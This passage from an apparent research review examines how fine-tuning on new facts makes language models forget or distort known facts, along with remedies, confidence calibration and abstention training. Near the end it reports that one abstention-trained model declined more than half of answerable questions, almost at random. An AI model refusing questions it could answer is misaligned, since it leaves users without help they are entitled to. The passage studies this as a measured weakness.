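WeaklyKnown facts are an exception. Accuracy on them fell from about 16% to 5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts, even though the training data contained no new facts that could interfere. When unknown facts were mixed in, accuracy was about 14%.

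### Overlap that all subjects share

The formula ranks the four kinds of subject correctly when each has 10,000 facts, but it fails when the number of facts varies, if the measured similarities are used as overlaps. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 give an accumulated overlap of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000. Ten thousand invented names can give at most 10,000, because a squared cosine cannot exceed 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while the names lowered it by 10.3.

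A likely reason is that much of the 0.45 is common to every subject asked about in the same way. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate this common part by writing each key as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i,$$

where *μ* is the same for all subjects and $e_i$ belongs to one of them. Two different keys then have an overlap of about *α*. A push through the common part moves all old facts in the same direction, but only if the new answers have something in common. When they are spread evenly over the possible answers, as the countries were, the pushes through the common part largely cancel. The damage then depends mainly on overlap beyond the common part, which would be close to zero for identifiers and larger for invented names.

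Palit and colleagues found the same contrast in a small language model. They taught it facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own list. They then fine-tuned it on new people. When the new people's details came from both lists, accuracy on both old groups declined slowly. When they came only from the second group's list, accuracy on the first group collapsed early, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The model was never retrained on the first group, so the facts it recovered must have survived the collapse.

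Fine-tuning can therefore make an old fact temporarily inaccessible through a shift shared by all old facts, and can also gradually erase it through interference from particular new facts.

### The words around the name

Kaplan and colleagues changed only the names in the question, whereas Dang and colleagues changed the question itself. Their invented people also appeared in reasoning tasks, where the model must recall a fact and then use it, for example to decide whether a birth year is odd. They trained one copy of the model on a task with known facts and another on the same task with unknown facts, then tested both on reworded versions. Token overlap is the share of tokens in the test text that also appear in the training text. The figures are averages over 12 tasks.

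| Test task | Example | Token overlap | Drop in accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training task | Is the number of [name]'s birth year an odd number? | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar words, same meaning | Is [name]'s birth year an odd number? | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar words, different meaning | Is the number of [name]'s birth year an even number? | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different words, same meaning | A long rewording about "the category of odd values" | 0.62 | 6.7 |
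| Different words, different meaning | How many years apart were two people born? | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Changing the words while keeping the meaning reduced the accuracy drop from 18.8% to 6.7%. The drop fell only to 16.6% when the meaning changed but the words stayed similar, and that effect may come from wording, because word overlap also fell from 0.97 to 0.89. If the drop changes linearly with overlap between 0.62 and 0.97, the 0.08 decrease in overlap would account for about 2.8 percentage points, more than the observed 2.2.

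This is good evidence that errors spread through shared wording, but the experiment covers a narrow range of meanings. The model has to recall the same person's birth year whether the question asks about odd or even numbers. Because the experiment varies what the model does with a fact much more than which fact it needs, it cannot rule out that meaning matters when the facts differ more, as birthplaces and record labels do.

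The unfamiliar wording may also have lowered accuracy for the copy trained on known facts. That alone would make the drop look smaller, because there would be less accuracy to lose. Checking this would require the accuracy of both copies on each version, but the paper reports only the drops.

Gong and colleagues measured a factuality gap that remained large even after radical rewording, which also fits this explanation poorly. They asked directly for facts, whereas the reasoning tasks had long answers with several steps, so wording may affect those tasks more.

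### Attention to the named person

Dang and colleagues think that shared wording spreads errors by drawing the model's attention away from names. More attention to "birth year" leaves less for "Darreus Hsiao", as in Ghosal and colleagues' theory of shortcuts, and the model may produce a plausible year that belongs to someone else. The same shift in attention happens when a new question uses the same words, but it may not happen when the question is worded differently.

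Their evidence is that accuracy and attention to names fell together, as described earlier. They measured attention just before the model produced the fact and averaged it over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to names was highest.

The penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the loss of accuracy on Wikidata questions, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further than without the penalty. This complicates the explanation above, because something else in the attention layers' outputs must have helped.

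Palit and colleagues provide a possible answer. In their small model, the shared shift came mostly from the weights that determine what an attention layer passes on, and very little from those that determine which tokens it attends to. That model had only attention layers, so the split may differ in ordinary models. Still, lower attention to a name may be a result of the damage as well as a cause.

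### Can names and wording both matter?

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for names and identifiers, so the wording around the subject was identical in both cases. A million identifier facts still did little damage, so shared wording alone is not enough to cause much damage. Dang and colleagues varied the wording of the reasoning tasks but not the kind of subject. The invented people in those tasks all had names from the same lists, with only 250 surnames for 3,000 people. Accuracy also fell on Wikidata questions about real people and places, so some damage reaches very different subjects, but it fell much less than on facts of the affected type about invented people. The heaviest damage may require both a similar subject and a similar question.

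Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap between names as semantic, but their experiment does not fully separate meaning from spelling. The model's representation of Bergadena resembles that of a city partly because the name contains pieces of real city names. Replacing those pieces with pieces of identifiers makes the name less city-like and also removes shared spelling, so either change could explain the graded result. The identifiers also all begin with "Loc_", which the model could use to keep the new facts apart from the old ones.

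Similar spelling of names explains little of the interference between real facts. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and checked which linked facts changed from correct to incorrect. Across about 139,000 pairs, the correlation between spelling similarity and such changes was 0.05. About 35% of facts became wrong when the names had little in common, compared with 63.5% when the names were nearly identical, but such names made up less than 1% of the pairs.

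Facts were more vulnerable when many other facts had the same answer, which suggests that similarity between subjects is not a complete explanation. This is compatible with the finding that the answers to new facts hardly matter, because Kaplan and colleagues did not compare common and rare answers among the old facts. Spelling is only a rough guide to internal similarity, so the weak correlation does not refute interference between keys.

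A cleaner experiment would first use ordinary text to teach a model that some oddly spelled names belong to cities. It would then train the model on new facts about those cities and, separately, on new facts about chemicals with equally odd names. If the city facts did more harm to the model's knowledge of Milan, meaning would matter even without shared spelling.

### Consequences for embedding scores

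If similar subjects cause the damage, a better similarity score would compare only the subjects rather than whole questions, using the tested model's own internal states. The questions about Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee differ only in the subject, so a sentence-embedding model may place them close together, although one kind of subject did about ten times as much damage as the other. The score should also subtract the similarity that all subjects share, for the reason given above.

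If shared wording causes the damage, sentence embeddings are partly useful because they respond to wording as well as topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences, differing by two words, whose cosine similarity rose from 0.96 to 0.98 when one of them was negated. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) found that separately computed embeddings did not reliably show whether two sentences with closely matched words meant the same thing.

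An embedding model that recognises paraphrases well would be a worse guide here than a simple count of shared tokens. It would give a high score to a question reworded with the same meaning, but Dang and colleagues measured a drop of only 6.7% on such questions. Using the language model's own states does not remove the difficulty either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a text's state is sometimes closer to that of an unrelated text with similar words than to that of its own paraphrase.

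Both explanations predict little interference between EntityQuestions and MMLU, which differ in subject and wording, and this fits the nearly unchanged MMLU scores in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The predictions differ for PopQA, because its people and places are similar to those in EntityQuestions but its templates often use other words. The single similarity score of 0.82 does not separate similarity in subject from similarity in wording.

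### Leaks into unrelated contexts

New facts can also affect a model's answers about quite different subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on one strange text at a time. After training on a text in which the colour associated with joy was vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

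They call this effect priming. They measured it on a set of unrelated prompts by dividing the probability of the new word after training by its probability before training, then averaging:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

A high ratio can exaggerate the problem, because a word that becomes 100 times more probable may still be rare. So the researchers also sampled text from the models and confirmed that the new words appeared more often.

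Priming was strong within a theme, such as colours, and much weaker across themes, such as from colours to countries or jobs. The best predictor of priming was the probability the original model had given the word in the training text. Among 1,320 texts, priming was common when this probability was below 0.001 and slight when it was higher. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern, even when they were 20 training steps apart.

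If two training sets are equally close to the test questions, the one with more surprising answers (those the model initially gave a low probability) is likely to leak more into the test answers. An overlap score cannot capture this difference. Answers to unknown facts often have a low initial probability, which may be one reason that training on them reduces accuracy.

An experiment with rewritten texts suggests that surprise helps cause priming. The researchers introduced "vermilion" gradually, through phrases such as "bright red-orange", to make the word less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in small Gemma and Llama models, while the models still learned the original statement. Why surprise matters remains unclear. In PaLM 2, priming rose as the model memorised the text, but this did not happen in the other two models.

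### Remedies as tests of the cause

A remedy that blocks one suspected cause can show whether that cause matters. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns new facts while staying close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy as the teacher, and continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}.$$

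The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% without it.

Limiting changes to the parameters worked less well than self-distillation. The best of four such methods left accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation and 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the associative-memory formula, because a limit on the size of a change applies whether or not the change affects Milan.

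One version applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. In the test with 10,000 invented names, the loss was about 3 points when these were the teacher's most probable tokens, and about 10 points, the same as with no penalty, when the researchers chose them at random. The damage therefore occurs through competition between plausible answers, such as Greece and Italy as the location of Milan.

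However, the success of self-distillation does not prove that overlapping subjects cause forgetting, because holding a model's outputs steady should help against almost any cause, provided the model has room for the new material. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with a similar penalty on text the model had generated itself, in experiments that did not involve similar names.

To test whether the damage occurs without learning new facts, the researchers trained only the attention layers. The model learned almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93.1%. Across different choices of trainable parameters, this accuracy fell as the model learned more unknown facts. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one group of them.

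Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts was about 82% before fine-tuning. It fell to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference between the two remedies is too small to show which is better.

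Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch method, which saves known facts for the end of training, worked better than a random order even when those facts made up only 5% of the training data. The improvement extended to Wikidata questions, and attention to names also recovered. The added facts concerned other people and could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions, so it must have kept many of the answers it had stopped giving.

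Palit and colleagues recovered hidden facts without any further training. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 on new facts, then removed from the change in each weight matrix the direction in which the matrix had changed most. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In one version, where the new facts were the manufacturers of real products from EntityQuestions, the edit brought the old facts back even though ordinary training never did.

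Longer training seems to cause more lasting damage. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented names, the internal states of known places moved away from their original positions and also relative to one another, which a shared shift alone would not cause. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that few-shot prompts closed less of the in-domain gap after training to convergence than after early stopping.

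## Whether a model's confidence still separates right from wrong answers

A wrong answer about an unfamiliar topic does less harm if the model withholds it. The usual method, selective answering, gives each answer a confidence score and shows only the answers above a threshold. This works on new topics only if the score still separates right answers from wrong ones. The evidence suggests that the score does this less well far from the training questions, because there it mostly reflects how strongly the model favors an answer, and the model strongly favors some false answers too.

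### One threshold for two kinds of question

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small language model to find answers in Wikipedia passages and used the probability of its top answer as the confidence score. At a score of 0.6, about 80% of answers were right on the familiar dataset, but only 45% on five unfamiliar ones. A threshold chosen on familiar questions would therefore accept far too many wrong answers to unfamiliar ones.

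On an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model could answer 48% while keeping 80% of its answers correct. Perfect confidence scores would have allowed 75%. A separate classifier, trained on familiar questions and questions from a different unfamiliar dataset to predict whether an answer was right, raised the share to 56%. When trained only on familiar questions, the classifier still reached 54%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the unfamiliar ones.

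The classifier hardly helped when all the test questions came from one dataset. The original scores could already rank answers within a dataset, but an answer with a score of 0.6 was more likely to be right in some datasets than in others. One of the classifier's most useful clues was the length of the passage, and closed-book questions have no passage.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

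In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a language model knows the answer to a closed-book question. The training target was the share of sampled answers that were correct. Yax and colleagues adapted this method to study what such training teaches. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five dataset variants in total.

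The researchers trained a copy of the model to predict, before seeing any answer, the probability that the original model gave to the correct option for each question. They kept whole topics out of training, such as ophthalmology in the medical set and philosophy in the academic set.

When the untrained models were asked how likely they were to be right, their replies had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the trained models' confidence came from a linear readout of their internal state rather than a written percentage. Still, the internal state clearly contains useful information that the written replies lacked.

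### Consistent and wrong

A correlation of 0.73 leaves room for many confident errors. To find out what the trained confidence measured, Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. If a question has *M* options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, its output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log M}.$$

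Output consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four descriptions of bromine and 0.01 to each of the others. Its output consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured description is correct, because the formula does not use the correct answer. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured description is the correct one, the red-brown liquid, and 0.01 if it is one of the others.

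On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). That confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

Yax and colleagues attribute this difference to how far the test questions are from the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic, multiplication by a single digit, was close to the training set, which included harder multiplications and other easy sums. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on academic and medical questions, confidence followed consistency. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency on every test set, including new topics from their own dataset.

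A model can learn how often it answers correctly on questions similar to those it was trained on. On other questions, its confidence reflects only how strongly it prefers one option over the others, and a strong preference for a wrong answer may look the same internally as one for a right answer. The range of questions that are similar enough seems to be small, since it did not include ophthalmology for models trained on 18 other categories of medical questions.

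### The test on individual questions

Yax and colleagues also tested the effect of distance on 38,581 individual test questions. For each one, they calculated

$$\Delta e = |\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}| - |\text{consistency} - \text{confidence}|,$$

using averages over all models and training runs. If confidence in the wrong answer about bromine were 0.80, this would be 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71, and the positive value would mean that confidence was closer to consistency. They repeated the calculation for each of the five training sets and compared the results with the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

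About 24,000 of the test questions are single-digit multiplications. They consist of 12,000 problems, each asked once with four answer options and once with ten. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the difference between arithmetic and the other questions. A separate correlation for medical questions would show whether distance also matters within a subject.

The result also depends on where the readout is attached. With the readout in the middle of the network instead of at the end, confidence followed consistency almost everywhere, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Confidence estimates also became less accurate overall.

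The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions, fairly small models compressed to 4-bit precision, and one embedding model. The confidence scores are also for answers from the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on facts. Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't already know might make its wrong answers more consistent and therefore harder to catch, but this experiment does not test that.

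### Larger models and open questions

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to state their confidence alongside an answer. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured the share that matched the most common answer. They converted this share into the accuracy that usually went with it, and trained the models to state that figure as their confidence.

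The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on the first three datasets together. Separation is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Test questions | In training? | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
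| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | No | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | No | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | No | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

Separation improved by an average of 0.17 on the familiar datasets and 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones. Calibration got worse on common misconceptions, where a model is especially likely to be consistent and wrong. That fits the findings of Yax and colleagues, although calibration error does not show whether confidence was too high or too low.

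In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues left out the conversion to accuracy and trained the model on raw consistency. On the familiar datasets, the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as before, but its calibration error was 0.27 higher. Consistency was therefore enough to rank the answers, but the conversion was needed to set the right level of confidence. That level can differ between topics, which may be why calibration transferred unevenly.

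Whether confidence training helps on other topics also depends on the training questions. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, a 2025 study, found that training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, improved results on medical cases, but training on the medical cases did not improve results on HotpotQA.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Abstention training teaches the model to decline questions directly, without using a confidence score. In the "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues described earlier, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

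Wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all test questions compared with training on the original answers, while right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%. Abstention therefore removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. But the test used the same relations as the training set, and the researchers did not report testing this model on unseen relations.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts sorted by relation, and tested it on unfamiliar questions from three other datasets. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one version to decline questions that the original model had got wrong. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for being sure when at least five of its ten sampled answers agreed and unsure otherwise, with an extra reward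 for correct answers.

The first three columns of figures show the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The abstention score, out of 100, is high when a model declines most of the questions the original model got wrong and few others. The last column is calculated from the original model's accuracy.

| Test questions | Right: original | Right: supervised | Right: reinforcement | Abstention: supervised | Abstention: reinforcement | Abstention: declining everything |
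|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (familiar) | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 | 79.6 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 48.0 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 77.2 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 |

On familiar questions, the supervised model lost few right answers and abstained well. On SciQ, it lost more than three quarters of the original model's right answers, and its abstention score was no better than that of a model that never answers. The reinforcement-learning version kept far more right answers, but TriviaQA was the only dataset where its abstention score was clearly better than that of a model that never answers.

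The training method seems to matter more than the signal. An and Xu trained two other versions on the same measure of agreement between sampled answers, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. On SciQ, the supervised version answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, and the reinforcement learning version answered 46.4% correctly.

Broader training data may also help. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same supervised method to the same Llama model but trained it on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On a combined score for answering and abstaining, the model reached 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, compared with 43.5 and 39.5 after training on ParaRel. The two papers graded answers differently, so only the large differences are meaningful. Training on only the quarter of the TriviaQA questions that were most clearly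 known or unknown raised the scores to 64.0 and 68.3.

Results conflict for newer models trained to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning and interprets its results on questions about obscure facts as a sign that abstention transfers beyond the training domains. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested that model and two others with retrieved documents also available, and found that abstention training only replaced attempted answers with refusals.

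One of the other two, Trust-Align 3B, declined 395 of the answerable questions, more than half. Before abstention training, the model had answered 43.2% of those 395 correctly, compared with 49.1% of all the answerable questions. The questions it declined were only slightly harder for it than average, so declining at random would have been almost as good.

### Reporting errors at each distance

A single accuracy figure can hide whether a model's confidence still separates right from wrong answers, partly because researchers calculate accuracy in different ways. Gekhman and colleagues divide the right answers by the number of questions the model answered, while An and colleagues divide them by the total number of questions. A model can score 100% under the first method by answering a single easy question, and under the second it gets no credit for declining to answer a question it would have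 gotten wrong.

An evaluator should report accuracy on the answered questions, the share of questions answered, and confident errors as a share of all questions. If the model answers a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of those right, confident errors are *c*(1 − *a*). The evaluator should report these figures separately for in-domain, near-domain and far-domain questions, because an average over all three could hide the fact that a model answers familiar questions well and declines nearly everything else.

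Evaluators should choose the confidence threshold using validation questions on familiar topics, then keep it fixed however far the test questions are from those topics, as a real product would. Choosing a new threshold for each test set would hide the problem that Kamath and colleagues found. Evaluators should also report results for a model that always answers and one that never does, since a high abstention score can mean very little on a hard test.

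The same figures would also help compare known-tuned and unknown-tuned models. Even when the factuality gap is zero, one model may be much better at withholding wrong answers. Accuracy is a poor proxy for this ability, because *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models are not necessarily better at abstaining.

Counting the wrong answers that a model gives every time would also help, because confidence based on consistency cannot catch them. Researchers could count them by repeating the sampling used for SliCK labels on the fine-tuned models. If a model gives the same wrong birthplace after all ten prompts, any threshold that lets through its equally consistent right answers will also let through the wrong birthplace.
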